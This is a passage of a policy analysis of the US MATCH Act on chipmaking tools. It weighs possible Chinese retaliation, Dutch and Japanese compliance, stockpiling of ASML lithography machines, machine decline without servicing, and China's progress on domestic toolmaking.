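China has threatened to respond to the bill but has not said how. Three days after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said it would "decisively take necessary measures" if it became law. The ministry did not threaten any ally by name. In May, as Trump arrived in Beijing to meet Xi Jinping, Chinese officials sharpened their criticism, complaining of "malicious blocking and suppression", according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*.

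The ministry often uses such language. In November it promised countermeasures if Washington persisted with limits on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Sometimes it follows through. In August China responded to two US agencies by tightening exports of drone parts to the United States and penalising six American organisations, among other steps. The ministry called its response restrained, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

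Two sets of Chinese rules could apply directly to an allied toolmaker. The first is the supply chain regime that China created in April 2026. The law firm CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* explains the detailed measures that followed on 22 June:

- The commerce ministry may investigate foreign companies that disrupt normal transactions with Chinese parties, as well as foreign states that discriminate against China.
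- A Chinese company may ask for an investigation, so SMIC could request one if ASML stopped repairing its machines.
- The ministry may restrict a company's trade, investment and dealings with Chinese parties, and bar its staff from entering or working in China.

The second set of rules targets foreign laws that reach into China. China has used it against an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb reports that China forbade organisations and individuals to carry out or help with the EU's investigative measures, with penalties including fines and trade restrictions. A similar order about the MATCH Act could make it illegal in China for ASML's local subsidiary to obey American rules.

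China could also pressure whole countries. In June it banned exports of goods with military uses to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list with tougher licensing, CMS reports. China holds about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). CSIS says the Netherlands depends on critical Chinese imports for its advanced manufacturing.

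China has a strong reason for restraint because severe penalties could drive away ASML, the only company that can supply most of the lithography machines and parts its chip plants need. That reason would weaken if ASML could no longer sell to those plants or repair their machines. Retaliation is therefore more likely under the strict April version of the bill than under one that lets BIS license repairs.

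### Would the Netherlands and Japan comply?

The 1980i is the best precedent because the United States restricted this Dutch machine without Dutch agreement. The Netherlands did not fight the rule for long. Within a year it adopted its own licence requirement, which returned licensing decisions to Dutch officials.

An ally facing the MATCH Act would have a similar choice, though with more at stake:

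| | The ally matches US controls | The ally misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on licences | Its own officials | BIS |
| Sales to covered facilities under the House committee text | Officials could approve a few | Prohibited |
| When controls start | By the deadline | When BIS issues regulations, with no fixed date |
| What the ally can tell Beijing | It changed its own rules under pressure | It changed nothing |

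The first two rows give reasons for allies to match US controls, and the last two give reasons to let the deadline pass. The reasons in the last two rows also reveal a flaw in the argument about political cover. A government that cared most about avoiding Chinese retaliation could do nothing and let BIS take the blame. Its toolmakers would lose much the same sales either way.

The Netherlands has usually cared more about controlling its own licensing. If the bill passes, the Dutch government will probably tighten its rules on immersion machines, restrict some spare parts and software, and ask Washington to accept the result. It could do this while still trying to prevent the act from taking effect, as Sjoerdsma has promised. A full ban on repair work is unlikely, since the government probably lacks the legal power to impose one in time.

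Japan is harder to predict because its government has said little. It followed the American controls in 2023 and depends on the United States for its defence, so it will probably comply at least in part. The threat of Chinese trade measures gives it a reason to comply quietly.

### Would Chinese buyers stockpile during the 150 days?

Chinese companies have stockpiled chipmaking tools ahead of controls before. Imports rose sharply just before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect in 2023, and an executive at the memory firm Neumonda told Fortune (2024) that Chinese companies bought heavily that year because they feared tighter American rules. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML DUV machines that China had stockpiled. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024 and less in 2025, according to industry figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese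 chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). That pattern is consistent with buying ahead of the US rules of December 2024, but the construction of new plants could also explain it.

The evidence for 2026 is mixed. The bill appeared at the start of April, but China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 19% in the first quarter to 14% in the second, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Machines take time to arrive after a customer orders them, so second-quarter sales may not reflect orders placed after the bill appeared. In October, Benchmark.pl's *Chińczycy rzucili się na sprzęt Holendrów. Chcą zrobić zapasy na 3 lata* (2026) reported that Chinese firms were rushing to build up three years' stock, and ASML's sales forecast implies a much stronger second half in China.

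ASML's production capacity limits how many machines buyers could add during the 150 days. At its planned output for 2026 and 2027, the company would build 54 to 70 immersion machines for all customers in that time. If China received the same 63% share as in 2025, it would get 34 to 44 of them. A full 90-day waiver would raise China's total to about 55 to 70. Chinese plants already run more than 300 ASML DUV machines, so these would add substantially to their capacity but not transform it.

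If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, Chinese buyers would have had 424 days of warning between its introduction and the deadline, 274 of them before the 150-day period began. A shorter deadline would therefore do less to prevent stockpiling than its supporters might hope. The Dutch government could do more, because most immersion machines already need a Dutch licence and officials could refuse applications during the talks. Spare parts are a bigger problem because they are cheaper, easier to store and harder to count than machines.

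### How fast would machines fail without servicing?

A stockpile is worth less if nobody can maintain it. Supporters of the bill expect a servicing ban to work quickly, but the published estimates come without calculations:

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by ChinaTalk | Advanced tools stop working within a year | Unnamed experts, no method |
| FDD Action | Huawei's machines become obsolete "within a few years" | No method |
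| ICSmart, a Chinese trade outlet | Limiting servicing as well as sales would hurt more than a sales ban alone | A comparison, with no timescale |

The second estimate is from FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), which endorses the bill, and TrendForce reports the third. A sound estimate would require data on how often the main parts fail, how many spares Chinese plants hold and how much of the work local engineers can do alone. Nobody has published those figures.

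The closest thing to a test began in October 2022, when the United States barred its own firms from servicing tools at advanced Chinese plants without a licence. The plants kept running, and according to Tom's Hardware, SMIC has since introduced a newer process, N+3, which it uses to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. This is good evidence that losing some suppliers' engineers does not shut a plant within a year. It is weaker evidence about lithography, because ASML kept working throughout and Tokyo Electron could replace some of what the American firms had provided.

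Chinese plants have also prepared for a cutoff. Tom's Hardware reports that they already use outside engineers and unofficial parts to rebuild older ASML machines. Beijing RSLaser, a Huawei-backed company, makes light sources that could replace some of those now coming from Japan and the United States. But it has mainly supplied older Chinese machines, and its lasers may not perform as well in ASML's.

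A slow decline therefore seems more likely than a sudden stop. Engineers could take parts from some machines to keep others running, but the plants would lose output each year as machines drifted out of adjustment. The most precise machines would degrade first, and older models might run for many years. The decline would be slower if BIS approved some repairs under the version of the bill Congress was negotiating in December.

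If the threat worked, it would also hurt some companies outside China. The Chinese memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, and CSIS warns that damage to their production would worsen a global shortage of memory chips. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. American companies building AI data centres would pay more, while Micron and its South Korean competitors would gain.

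### Could Chinese toolmakers replace what is cut off?

Whether the threat would bring allies into line depends on the tool. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) measured Chinese firms' shares of the world market in 2025 in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, a Georgetown University study. Tom's Hardware reports figures from China's chip industry association on what Chinese plants bought that year.

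| Tool | Chinese share of the world market | Chinese share of purchases by plants in China |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | 10.2%, including cleaning tools | Over 40% |
| Deposition | 9.8% | Over 40% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | 18%, mostly tools for older chips and packaging |

The two lithography figures cannot both measure value. China buys about a third of ASML's output, so if Chinese firms had 18% of the Chinese market by value, their share of the world market would be far above 0.2%. The industry association was probably counting machines, which gives a cheap tool the same weight as an expensive one. The Korean report *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) supports this reading, citing a Chinese research firm's finding that domestic tools made up 35% of those installed but only 23% of spending.

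Even the lower figure is well above the 14% of 2023. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, industry executives said that SMIC, CXMT and YMTC had made striking progress in replacing foreign tools for etching, deposition and measurement. If Tokyo Electron had to leave these companies' plants, Chinese competitors could take over much of its business within a few years, though their tools might work more slowly. Japan matching US controls on these tools would therefore delay China less than the Netherlands matching them on lithography.

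China now has an immersion machine. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai firm, helped to develop it, and SMIC and Huawei are testing it. Huawei also finances parts suppliers and persuades chip plants to try the machines. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, compares Huawei's role to project management and says a prototype achieves nothing by itself.

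Reports differ on how many machines China can build. Reuters reported a target of about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for a state-owned company that absorbed some of Yuliangsheng's engineers. The Financial Times reported 12 by the end of 2026 for Yuliangsheng itself, according to TrendForce. China bought about 83 immersion machines from ASML in 2025, so meeting the 2027 target would replace about a quarter of that number. If output then doubled every year, it would reach 80 in 2029.

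That schedule is optimistic. The Financial Times compared the Chinese design to an ASML model from 2008, and its developers have not disclosed how many wafers it can process per hour. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* reports that UBS, the Swiss bank, puts Chinese lithography at roughly ASML's 2004 level and expects it to need several more years to approach the productivity of ASML's machines. Plants would need more Chinese machines than ASML machines to make the same number of chips.

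The machines also depend on foreign parts. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from the second-hand market. Many other critical parts are Japanese, and delays in getting them have limited output in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The MATCH Act would cover Chinese toolmakers' own factories, so Japan would have to cut off these parts to match the American controls. Japan's compliance could matter more for these parts than for finished tools.

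Critics, including CSIS and ASML, argue that a ban would speed up China's own toolmaking, but the extra effort it could produce is probably smaller than they suggest. A ban would certainly give Chinese plants a reason to accept unproven machines, which they have been reluctant to do while ASML's were available. But Beijing was already pushing hard before the bill existed. Since December 2025 it has required chip plants to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese firms, and it is directing money from a $47.5 billion state fund towards lithography.

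People in China's chip industry also seem to see the bill as a real danger. In June a policy employee at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, published an article on why chip firms see it as a major threat, according to Trivium China's *Why China's chip industry fears the MATCH Act* (2026). In March the heads of several leading Chinese chip and tool companies called their own tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak", though they were asking for government support and so had reason to sound gloomy.

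Chinese EUV machines would end the country's dependence on ASML's older technology, but they are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not made a chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Three people told Reuters that export controls had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's chip production, according to a copy of the article on SemiWiki. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published Brian Mast's prediction that China will be unable to make advanced chips without foreign tools "for years to come". That prediction is therefore reasonable for new lithography machines.
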